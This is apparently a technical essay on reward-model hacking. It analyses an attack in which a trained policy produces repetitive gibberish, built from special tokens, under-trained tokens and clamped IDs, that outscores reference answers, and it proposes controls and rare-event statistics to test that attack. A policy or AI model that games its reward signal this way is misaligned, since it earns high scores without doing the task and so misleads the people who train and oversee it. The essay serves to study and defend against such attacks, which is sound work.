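All ten distributions had positive skew, so most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. On the smaller GRM model, the highest score was +4.6, about seven standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest was only about three below it. Most of the top-scoring tokens were reasonable answers to the question, with "LOVE" first, followed by words such as "felicity" and "wonder". A long upper tail may therefore come from a few good answers, and one has to read the texts in it to find out.

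Scoring every token in the vocabulary gives an exact count of those that beat a reference answer. If "Love" is the reference answer, eight tokens outscore it on the GRM model built on Llama 3.2, or about 0.006% of the vocabulary. They are forms of "freedom", "love", "life", "connection" and "imagination", and one of them, ".life", looks like code. A random sample of 800 tokens would have about a 95% chance of missing all eight.

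### Similar models, different scores

The reward models gave their lowest scores to different tokens. The two GRM models come from the same developer, but one gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mainly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Ordinary names for minority groups also appeared near the bottom of both lists. Those words are familiar, so a low score, like a high one, may come from a specific learned association.

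To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues also used the models to rank more than 7,000 people, things and ideas from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models averaged 0.55, so on average they ordered roughly three-quarters of all pairs of items the same way. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

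Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model also affected the rankings. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), studies inherited preferences by training reward models under controlled conditions and scoring every token again. Such inheritance matters for any test that uses a second reward model, because two models with the same base may share an oddity that neither learned from human preferences.

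Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Word frequency had a statistically significant positive effect on eight of the ten models for the original prompt, on all ten when the prompt asked for the "best" thing and on seven when it asked for the "worst". Some of this could reflect that positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for the words' emotional tone, the effect was significant in five, two and eight models respectively, so it holds for some combinations of model and prompt but not all. Where it does, text from the random-token baseline may score lower than equally meaningless text made of common words, because uniform sampling draws an obscure fragment as often as "the".

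Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly altered the rankings. Changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should. But many tokens scored low on both "best" and "worst", and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. Only part of a token's score therefore depends on the prompt, and a baseline that uses one prompt can't separate that part from the rest.

### Longer answers

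An exhaustive search has no sampling error, but it becomes impractical after only a few tokens. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses. At a million scores per second, a very generous rate, scoring them all would take 18 hours, and scoring all the three-token responses would take more than 500 years.

To search for longer responses, Christian and colleagues applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the smaller GRM model. This method repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to propose swaps likely to move the score in the desired direction. For the original prompt, the highest-scoring three-token response they found was "LIFE." after a pair of asterisks, which scored +9.4, compared with +4.6 for the highest-scoring single token. The lowest score they found fell from −9.6 for one token to −12.6 for three. Slightly longer responses can therefore score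 outside the range for single tokens.

For a version of the question that didn't ask for one word, the search produced a longer response that scored +9.7 and included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The response is ungrammatical but clearly about love, and other high-scoring responses stressed that the question is subjective. The lowest-scoring responses were strings of programming terms. On this model, the search mostly found exaggerated versions of plausible answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack found text with no apparent meaning. The experiments used different reward models, response lengths and amounts of searching, any of which may explain the difference.

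### What a baseline should report

One average for "random text" can't represent all this variation, and it can hide the scores that matter most. Suppose 800 strange texts have a mean score of −3 and a reference answer scores +17. All the texts may have scored between −4 and −2, or 792 of them may have scored about −3.4 and the other eight +37. In the second case, a short search would find a text that outscores the reference answer.

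A useful baseline gives a separate score distribution for each reward model and each kind of strange text. It should include the median, upper percentiles and highest score, each measured as the gap from the reference answer's score on the same prompt. Pooling the kinds could hide a small batch of high-scoring shuffled sentences among many low-scoring random tokens. The researcher should also publish the highest-scoring texts so that readers can check whether the scores are errors or the texts are good answers.

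Graded corruption fits this format well. One would start with a good answer, corrupt it at rates from 0% to 100%, and compare every version with the clean original. LeVine and colleagues' pairs did not include this comparison. The curves would show whether the score falls steadily as the text loses its meaning or rises again. Each curve should come with the number of texts scored, because the highest score in a sample tends to increase as the sample grows.

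## Controls matched to the attack's own text

To judge an attack, a researcher needs unoptimised text that resembles the attack's output. Uniformly random tokens are a poor match because they have the same length as the longest attack responses but little else in common with them. Zhang and colleagues describe their trained policies' output as highly repetitive and almost deterministic. On the Qwen model, it repeats Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of code such as "assertNotNull". On the Llama model, it is mostly reserved special tokens mixed with word fragments.

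Each of these differences is a rival explanation for the gap in scores. The reward model may give inflated scores to any repetitive text, or to any text with many special tokens. If so, the search only had to find that kind of text, and the particular pattern it found hardly matters. A matched control tests such an explanation by checking whether unoptimised text with the same property also scores highly. The researcher can use the attack's machinery without the training, or change one property of the finished attack text at a time.

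### The attacker before training

Zhang and colleagues' untrained attacker uses the same setup as the attack, but with the policy as it was before any training. The policy answered the prompts, and the same shuffled vocabulary scrambled its answers. The table compares these scrambled answers with other texts on the Llama model.

| Text | Mean score | Beat rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
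| Uniformly random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100.0% |

Training raised the average score by about 62 points while the scrambling step stayed the same. This is better evidence than the random-token baseline that the search produced the high scores, because the control's vocabulary is known and its text reached the reward model in the same way as the attack's text did.

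The untrained attacker's text is a substitution cipher. Each token in an ordinary answer always turns into the same wrong token, so the scrambled text is about as repetitive as prose. If one very common token makes up 5% of a 2,048-token answer, its replacement appears about 100 times. Those appearances alone give about 5,000 pairs of matching tokens, compared with about 16 in a whole sequence drawn uniformly from Llama's 128,256 tokens. The text's low average score is evidence that this much repetition doesn't lead to a high score. The trained attack is far more repetitive, though, so its level of repetition still needs a control.

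The scores of the two kinds of unoptimised gibberish differ by almost 15 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 2.5 million to one that a person would prefer uniform noise to scrambled prose. Nobody has such a strong preference between two kinds of nonsense, so the scores must reflect something other than quality. The average score of a "gibberish" control also depends heavily on which gibberish the researcher chooses.

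The difference probably isn't due to an unlucky shuffle. The attacks that use another model's vocabulary also started low, at about −17 on the Llama model and −15 on the Qwen model, although Zhang and colleagues measured these scores during training rather than on the test prompts. Scrambled prose thus scored below uniform tokens on both reward models. Length is one possible reason, since an ordinary answer usually ends long before 2,048 tokens. Scoring uniform sequences of the same lengths as the untrained policy's answers would test this.

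The scrambled prose had a lower average than the uniform tokens but a higher beat rate. Nine of its 800 responses (1.125%) outscored a reference answer, while none of the uniform sequences did. So the scores of scrambled prose have a longer upper tail. Anyone repeating the control should read the responses in that tail, because they show which kinds of gibberish score well before any training.

Comparison with the untrained attacker can't explain why the trained text scores high. Training may have changed the text's length, choice of tokens and amount of repetition all at once, and any of these could have raised the score.

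### Cutting the attack short

Zhang and colleagues also cut the finished attack responses short at intervals of 256 tokens. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions shorter than 1,024 tokens. On the Llama model, the first 1,792 of the 2,048 tokens scored about +7, well below the average for GPT-5's answers, and adding the last 256 raised the score above +30.

This result makes several simple explanations unlikely. If a single phrase added 40 points wherever it occurred, the score should have jumped early, because the text repeats the same fragments throughout, though the phrase might still occur only near the end. The tokens the attack uses most aren't sufficient, since the shortened responses are full of them. Length alone isn't enough, because uniform sequences of 2,048 tokens scored low.

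Zhang and colleagues conclude that certain token patterns trigger extreme scores only when the text is long enough. This is plausible, but cutting off the end of a response also removes whatever the last 256 tokens contain and changes the text just before the point where the network computes its score. If the extreme scores depend on the ending, a short response with the right ending might score just as extremely.

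The training could also have produced this pattern without any general rule about length. When a policy's responses run to the 2,048-token limit, it receives scores only for text of that length, so nothing in the training favours text whose first 1,792 tokens would score well on their own.

Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help to separate these explanations. The likely cause would be length if the score fell about as far, or the ending if the score stayed above +30. A researcher could also continue the pattern beyond 2,048 tokens. Scores should stay high if the reward model has learned to favour long runs of these tokens, but drop if the peak is isolated to one length.

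### A token that the mapping made common

For the attack on the Llama model using Qwen's vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues clamped token IDs that were too large for Llama's smaller vocabulary, replacing each with the last valid ID. The attack's output is full of one token, reserved special token number 247. If that token has the last valid ID, it may be abundant simply because of the clamping.

Reserved token 247 is very probably the last token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. A reply in HV-Khurdula's thread *tokenizer.vocab_size is 128000, however len(tokenizer) is 128256*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the layout for the closely related Llama 3.2, whose 256 special tokens have IDs from 128,000 to 128,255. The reserved tokens are numbered from 0, so if eight of the special tokens have names of their own, the other 248 run from 0 to 247, and number 247 comes last. Looking up ID 128,255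 in the tokenizer file for Llama 3.1 would settle the question.

The clamping affects a large part of Qwen's vocabulary. According to *How to understand the special tokens?*, a forum discussion of a Qwen tokenizer, the special tokens start at ID 151,643. Of the 151,643 ordinary tokens before them, those with IDs above 128,255 number

151,642 − 128,255 = 23,387,

or about 15%. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the ordinary Qwen tokens, about 316 would turn into the last Llama token.

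The policy therefore had more than 23,000 ways to produce this token and only one way to produce nearly any other, so a search will try this token very often. If the reward model happens to score long runs of it highly, the attack may have found a quirk that it would never have reached with a different mapping.

Zhang and colleagues may have accidentally tested part of this explanation with their random-token baseline. If they drew the baseline's IDs from Qwen's vocabulary and clamped them too, each random sequence on the Llama model contained about 316 copies of the last token, yet the average score was only −3.42. In that case, scattered copies of that token are not enough to produce a high score. A text made up mostly of that token might still score high, though 1,792 tokens of such text scored only about +7 in the truncation test.

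Three of the four attacks succeeded without clamping, so success doesn't require it. In the shuffled-vocabulary attacks, the policy and the reward model use the same tokenizer, so every token has exactly one replacement. On the Llama model, the shuffled-vocabulary attack scored 10 points higher than the attack with clamping. Neither attack on the Qwen model involves clamping, because Qwen's vocabulary contains all of Llama's IDs.

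Special tokens could still contribute to those three. If the shuffle covers the whole vocabulary, it turns some ordinary tokens into special ones, and the policy can learn to write them. The attack with clamping may also rely on a different weakness from the others, in which case their success does not help explain it.

A researcher could test the role of token 247 directly by editing the finished text, replacing every copy with another reserved token in one version and with a randomly chosen ordinary token in another. If only the ordinary token lowers the score, the fault probably concerns reserved tokens in general. If both replacements lower it, the score depends on token 247 in particular. If neither does, the explanation must lie elsewhere in the text.

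A researcher can also test whether an attack depends on special tokens by decoding the attack text and tokenizing it again with the tokenizer's option for splitting special tokens turned on. This option is off in the configuration shown in the forum discussion, so the tokenizer turns the written name of a special token into the token itself. Turning it on makes the tokenizer break the name into ordinary fragments. If the attack text then loses its high score, the fault is real but depends on special tokens, which developers have little reason to accept inside a response.

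### Tokens that hardly appear in training

Reserved tokens may well cause odd behaviour, because their embeddings may contain little or no information from training. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the network, and training adjusts it when the token appears in the text. Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, so the vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the training text. In the original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, more than 200 reserved tokens have all-zero embeddings, so the network can't tell them apart.

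*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding such under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for causing unwanted behaviour in language models. The method uses the tokenizer and the model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then prompts the model to see whether it can handle them. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it confirmed 556 of the 2,540 candidates tested.

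Those 556 tokens make up about 0.4% of a vocabulary of 128,256, so a uniformly random sequence of 2,048 tokens contains about nine of them on average. The random-token baseline therefore only tests text with a few under-trained tokens, while a search can easily produce text that consists largely of them.

The two papers have at least one token in common. Land and Bartolo list "итися", a Ukrainian verb ending, as an under-trained token in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and Zhang and colleagues print a sample of attack text that contains the same fragment. A single match could easily be a coincidence, especially since the smaller Llama model may treat the token differently, but it is a good reason to compare the full lists.

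Land and Bartolo studied language models, so someone would have to repeat their tests on the reward models. Most of the results probably carry over, because a token missing from an enormous pretraining corpus is unlikely to appear often in a much smaller set of preference comparisons.

A researcher could first compare the share of under-trained tokens in the attack text with the share in the untrained attacker's text. A much higher share in the attack text would mean that training had moved the policy toward these tokens. To test whether they cause the high scores, the researcher would then build new sequences from randomly chosen under-trained tokens, with as much repetition as the attack has. If most of these sequences outscored the reference answers, the reward model would be inflating the scores of this kind of strange text in general, and the search would have contributed little. Low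 scores would mean that the attack depends on something more specific.

This kind of fault would fall between erratic scoring and a wrong rule. No comparison taught the reward model that the token was good, so it hasn't learned a rule in the usual sense. But the token might raise the score on every prompt, which would make the fault a reproducible blind spot. Filtering out the token would be an easy fix.

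### Rearranging the attack's tokens

Zhang and colleagues report only one control that reuses the attack's own text, which is cutting the responses short. The controls in the rest of this section are proposals. Most need no training, only more scores from the reward model.

Shuffling the tokens within each attack response would change their order but keep the response's length and token counts. If the shuffled text still outscored the reference answers, the high scores would depend mainly on the mix of tokens. If it scored about as low as the untrained attacker's text, the order would matter, which would support the claim that the search found token patterns.

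Shuffling is less clean than it sounds when the text is very repetitive. Suppose that a response consists of one fragment of four different tokens, repeated 512 times. After shuffling, any four neighbouring tokens reproduce the fragment with a probability of about

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256.

The fragment could start at 2,045 places in the shuffled text, so it still appears about eight times. If a few occurrences are enough to fool the reward model, the shuffled text will score high even though the order matters. Reversing the response avoids this problem. The reversed text has the same length, token counts and repetition, but the original fragment never appears in it.

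Both versions should reach the reward model by the same route as the attack text. If that route decodes the tokens and tokenizes the text again, neighbouring fragments may merge into new tokens, so the researcher would need to check that the token counts still match.

A looser control would build new sequences by drawing tokens at random, using their frequencies in all the attack responses combined. A token that makes up 30% of the attack text would make up about 30% of each new sequence. Unlike shuffled responses, these sequences don't keep the mix of tokens in any one response. If shuffled responses scored high and the new sequences didn't, the score would depend on certain tokens occurring together. If both scored high, the search would have found a set of tokens that the reward model overrates, not a pattern. That would still be a discovery, because uniformly random tokens don't have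 the same effect.

The same method can check for a general preference for common tokens, like the one Christian and colleagues found in single-token answers. A researcher could also draw random sequences using the token frequencies of ordinary English. These would be as meaningless as uniform sequences but would contain far fewer obscure fragments, so the difference in score would show how much rare tokens lower the uniform baseline's score.

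### Repeating random fragments

None of these controls tests repetition separately from the attack's choice of tokens. To test it, a researcher could pick a few tokens at random, repeat them until the sequence is as long as the attack text, and do this many times with fragments of different lengths. This is the most important missing control, because extreme repetition is the most obvious property of the attack text and uniform sampling almost never produces it.

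If most repeated fragments outscored the reference answers, the reward model would be overrating repetitive text in general, and Zhang and colleagues' policy would have needed to learn only to repeat itself. If one fragment in a hundred did, the reward model would be scoring such text erratically or overrating certain tokens when they recur. In either case, a short search would find a fragment that outscored the reference answers. If none of many thousands did, the attack would depend on something much rarer than repetition.

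Single-token fragments don't need to be sampled, because a researcher could repeat each of the 128,256 tokens in the Llama vocabulary 2,048 times and score every resulting sequence. This would take about 263 million tokens for one prompt, which is manageable for a model of this size. The results would show which tokens the reward model overrates when they fill a response, and whether reserved or under-trained tokens are common among them. Christian and colleagues took the same exhaustive approach with single-token answers, but the repeated-token sequences would be much closer to the attack's text.

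### Other prompts and new runs

Zhang and colleagues report that their policies converge on a narrow range of text, so the responses to different prompts may be nearly identical. In that case, an attack's success on 100 prompts shows only that one text works with all of them. Counting the distinct responses, or measuring how many tokens they share, would show how much independent evidence there is.

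If the responses do differ, a researcher can swap their prompts. With one attack response for each of the 100 test prompts, scoring every response as an answer to every prompt gives a grid of 10,000 scores. Each response is then compared with the reference answer to the prompt it is paired with.

If the responses still win after the swap, the prompt has little effect on how the reward model scores this text, and the successes on many prompts are only weak evidence of a learned rule. If they lose, the policy has fitted its gibberish to each prompt. A single peak can't explain that, so the reward model would have to be overrating some relation between the prompt and the response. Mixed results, such as a response that wins on creative-writing prompts but loses on factual questions, would help narrow down what the reward model is responding to.

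The last control is to repeat the whole attack with new seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. It is the only proposed control that requires more training. In the shuffled-vocabulary attack, each run should also use a new shuffle, so the policy has to write completely different text to produce the same tokens for the reward model.

If several runs ended in the same fragments after scrambling, the reward model would be the most likely cause, because the policies would have reached those fragments from different starting points. If every run ended in unrelated text, the reward model might have many separate peaks, as erratic scoring predicts, or the texts might share a property that isn't obvious from reading them, such as a certain degree of repetition. Shuffling, reversing and shortening the text from each run would help tell these explanations apart, because texts that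 score highly for the same reason should lose their high scores under the same changes.

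## How rare high scores are, and how hard the search looked

Zhang and colleagues compared 800 random sequences per reward model with text found by a search that had scored hundreds of thousands of responses. A search that long would find rarer text than a small sample does, even if it were no better than drawing at random. Testing whether luck could explain the attack therefore requires estimating how often random text wins and how many tries the search had.

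### What zero wins in 800 can prove

On the Llama model, no random sequence outscored its reference answer. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the observed p is zero, as if 800 draws had measured the win rate perfectly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such normal approximations when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items, but with no wins the formula fails to measure uncertainty at any sample size.

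The exact calculation is just as easy. If each sequence wins with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no wins in n draws is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For n = 800 the bound is 0.37%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.)

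It is debatable whether n should be 800, because the baseline has eight sequences for each of 100 prompts, and all eight are compared with the same reference answer. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), every observation counts separately if the results within a group are uncorrelated, but each group counts as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated, which would make n 100 and raise the bound to 2.95%. For cases in between, *GYROval* (2026) gives the survey statistician Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the 800 sequences count as about 178 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.7%. Because the baseline had no wins, it contains no information about ρ, so a researcher can't use it to choose between these figures.

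The 0.37% bound is correct for these 100 prompts, because the researchers drew the sequences independently. For a claim about prompts in general, 3% is the safer bound. Suppose, for example, that 2% of all prompts have a reference answer that scores so low that almost any text beats it. A random sample of 100 prompts would miss all of them 13% of the time, and drawing more sequences for the same prompts would not help.

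The Qwen model's eight wins in 800 draws give an upper bound of 1.8% on its win rate if the draws count separately. If all eight wins came from one prompt, the result is better described as one prompt in 100, with an upper bound of 4.7%.

### Matching the search budget

The training curve in the first version of the paper runs for 1,500 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so the attack scored about

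1,500 × 64 × 8 = 768,000

responses, or 960 times as many as the random baseline. A win rate of 0.37%, which the baseline can't exclude, would produce about 2,900 winning sequences in that many random draws. Even a win rate of one in a million would give random sampling a 54% chance of at least one win in 768,000 draws.

The direct way to close this gap is to score 768,000 random sequences. That takes about as much reward-model computation as the attack did, and no training. Bringing the upper bound down to one in 768,000 would take three times as many sequences, about 2.3 million.

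The comparison should also be fair to the attack, whose trained policies outscored the reference answer on nearly every response to prompts unseen in training. To test random sequences the same way, the researcher would take the highest-scoring ones from the 768,000 draws and pair each with all 100 test prompts.

A second version of this control would sample from the untrained attacker, whose scrambled prose won nine times in 800 on the Llama model. At that rate, 768,000 draws would contain about 8,600 wins, though many might come from a few prompts with low-scoring reference answers. Sampling without reinforcement learning is therefore enough to find some gibberish that beats some reference answer. Training made the attacker win reliably and by a large margin.

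The way the score rose during training rules out the most chaotic kind of erratic scoring. If a reward model scored gibberish like a hash function, a program that turns any text into a random-looking number, changing one token would change the score completely. A policy would have almost nothing to learn from such scores, and training would hardly do better than random sampling. In the first version of the paper, the mean reward grew slowly for about 500 steps, or 256,000 responses, and then climbed. For the policy to improve at all, similar pieces of gibberish must get somewhat similar scores. This doesn't establish that the reward model follows a wrong rule, because a single peak in the scores with gentle slopes would also guide a search.

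### Guessing the best of 768,000

Nobody has published the budget-matched baseline, but we can make a rough guess at its result from the 800 scores. For the Llama model, Zhang and colleagues report that the lowest, mean and highest of each prompt's eight random scores average −4.16, −3.42 and −2.33. The figures below are calculated from those three averages, not measured.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of eight draws lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. The full range of 1.83 points then implies a standard deviation of 0.64 points, and the upper half of the range implies 0.77. The highest of 768,000 normal draws lies about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the best random sequence would score between

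−3.42 + 4.8 × 0.64 ≈ −0.3 and −3.42 + 4.8 × 0.77 ≈ +0.3.

That is about 17 points below the average reference answer and more than 30 below the attacks. Under a normal distribution, chance would not explain gaps this large.

But the scores don't look quite normal. The average maximum lies 1.09 points above the mean and the average minimum only 0.74 below it, so the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Extrapolating from eight draws to 768,000 depends almost entirely on the shape of that tail. The table fits three standard curves to the same upper gap of 1.09 points:

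| Assumed shape | Typical best of 768,000 | Expected number above +17.48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | about 0 | none |
| Exponential | about +5 | about one in a billion |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | about +50 | about ten |

All three curves are compatible with no wins in 800, since the expected number is only about 0.01 even under the last one. But under that last curve, random sampling with the attack's budget would have found text that scores as high as the attack's. So we can't use the published baseline to rule out luck without making an assumption about the tail.

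The third curve is a pessimistic choice, and the data don't support it any better than the other two. More seriously, any curve fitted to ordinary random text describes typical noise, so it can't predict how the reward model scores long repetitive passages.

The Qwen model's scores show how averages can mislead. Its random scores were nearly symmetrical, with an average minimum of −9.05, mean of −7.94 and maximum of −6.87, so a normal curve predicts a best score of about −4 in 768,000 draws. The average reference answer scored +8.12, yet eight of the 800 sequences beat a reference answer. This probably happened because one or more reference answers scored very low, not because the random scores were extreme. If eight different prompts had each had one sequence at +8.12, those prompts alone would have raised the average gap between maximum and mean to more than 1.1 points, but the whole observed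 gap is 1.07.

### Heavy and light tails

In an earlier study, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the shape of the tail and asked whether a KL penalty can protect a policy from its reward model's errors.

Write F(x) for the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · F(x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0,

which means that F shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while Student's t is heavy-tailed. Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited input length can't have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

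The difference matters because of how cheaply a policy can exploit rare high scores. Suppose that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of rewards above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to one in a thousand. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward and costs about

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats,

far less than the 6 nats of a best-of-1,000 search. If the reward instead exceeds t with probability e^−t, the same change costs about 10 nats. Aiming at even higher rewards makes the first cost shrink toward zero but leaves the second where it is.

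Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed reward. When the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, a policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while its answers get no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the answers.

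They also simulated best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536, scoring each candidate as quality plus error. With normal errors, the quality of the selected candidate kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student's t errors, in five of six cases it rose at first, then began to decline at around a hundred to a thousand candidates. So a reward model that is safe to use for a short search may be harmful if the search runs longer.

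### Scoring 30,000 random sequences

To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens with two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both were modest even by 2024 standards. The researchers also had Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

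The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on text written by Llama did too, though with a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores on random tokens had a slight right skew, like the scores in the later Llama baseline, and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. One outlier in a comparison with the exponential distribution could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, a standard statistic that should stabilize when a tail is heavy, stayed around 0.20 for the higher scores but fluctuated for the lower ones. The researchers judged the result ambiguous but leaned toward a light tail, partly because text from a chat model is closer to what a policy starts with.

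This sample was 37 times larger than the 2026 baseline, but it still can't show much about events rarer than one in 10,000. It also has no reference answers, so it shows the shape of the score distribution but not how far the best random text was from beating a reference answer.

Even a light tail would not guarantee that optimising for the score improves quality. Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall under optimisation, which the theorem rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice, and they give an example of why this matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and errors are large only for responses of middling quality and zero for all others. At every quality level, the errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet selecting strongly for high scores yields only average responses,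 because only those have large errors. Strong selection could likewise favour gibberish if a reward model's errors are large on gibberish but small on ordinary answers.

### A weak search in 2024 and a strong one in 2026

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores on Starling. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of the token-swapping method that Christian and colleagues later applied to short answers. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on 133-token inputs. The best text scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama 2 was −1339.70, or about −10 nats per token.

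The researchers then imagined a policy that gives this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence and its gain in average reward would be

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats,

gain ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.0257 points.

The paper's formulas contain two sign errors. The printed KL expression is negative, and the printed gain subtracts 0.3329, which gives 0.0190 instead of the stated 0.02571. Both stated results are right if Llama's average reward was −0.3329. With the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a policy could match best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million draws, so the strange text was a very inefficient way to raise reward.

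Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored 16 and 26 points above GPT-5's answers on the Llama model. The highest-scoring text from 2024 was only 2.6 points above an average chat response. The difference is large, though points on different reward models aren't strictly comparable.

The later attack used a different reward model and much longer text than the earlier one, and its policy could carry over what it had learned from one response to the next. The attack text lost its high score when shortened, so a search limited to 133 tokens would probably have missed this weakness. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that high scores don't exist, and Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that more powerful methods might find them.

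The later attack doesn't show that the tail is heavy, though. There are about 10^10,461 sequences of 2,048 Llama tokens, so an enormous number of them could score +40 and still be too rare to appear in any random sample. The tail is heavy only if high scores are common enough for a policy to reach them with little KL divergence. The 2026 attack had no KL penalty, so it could reach any text, however improbable.

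### Why random errors are a poor guide to the worst case

The gap between random sampling and directed search is easiest to calculate for a linear image classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each of an image's numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks a category according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, so a change in a random direction moves the total about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, as far as a change of the same size in the direction that moves it most.

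Suppose we add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every number in the image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest misclassified image is then only 2.3s from the original, while a typical noisy copy is about 55s away. If errors were ten million times rarer, at one in a billion noisy copies, the nearest misclassified image would still be only 6s away.

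These figures don't apply directly to reward models, which aren't linear and take text, where there is no comparable measure of distance. But they do show how a model can make no errors in a test on random inputs and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' network, for example, never labelled noise as a truck until they adjusted the noise slightly.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

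It is possible to measure a very small win rate without drawing billions of sequences. The basic method is importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution in which wins are common and then corrects for the change. If p(u) is the original probability of a text u and q(u) is its probability under the new distribution, then

P(win) = average over draws from q of [ p(u)/q(u) if u wins, otherwise 0 ].

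The imaginary reward model adds 40 points to any response containing one particular run of three tokens, which appears in only about two in a trillion random sequences. A researcher who knows the run can plant it at a random place in otherwise random text. Nearly every such sequence scores high. Each has a weight p/q, its probability under purely random sampling divided by its probability under planting, of about 2,046 / 100,000³, so a few draws are enough to estimate the correct frequency of high scores, 2 × 10⁻¹².

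Usually nobody knows in advance what to plant. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that have to discover it. The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were at most a few dozen tokens long, drawn independently from eight distributions such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model's most probable next token was one particular target.

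To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through each model for each distribution. They chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With so few calls, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One shifts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to see which tokens favour the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score. Two further methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary samples, without looking for an example of the event. The table converts the published squared errors into the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong:

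| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to output scores | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of five is acceptable when the question is whether a probability is nearer 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. The second row is a reason to be cautious about the normal-tail estimate for random gibberish, because fitting a normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. All these figures make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be on a reward model, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. Nobody has such known values for a reward model's extreme scores.

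### Measuring how often gibberish wins

The random-walk method would transfer to reward models fairly directly. The rare event is that a random sequence u outscores the reference answer to prompt x, and the new distribution would be

q(u) ∝ p(u) · exp( r(x, u) / T ).

The temperature T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. If it is too high, the walk never finds a win, and if it is too low, the walk gets stuck near the first peak it reaches. The researcher would run many walks from different random starting points, discard the early steps of each, and average the weights of the wins. Testing the method first on lower bars, which ordinary sampling can also measure, would show how far to trust it on the reference answer.

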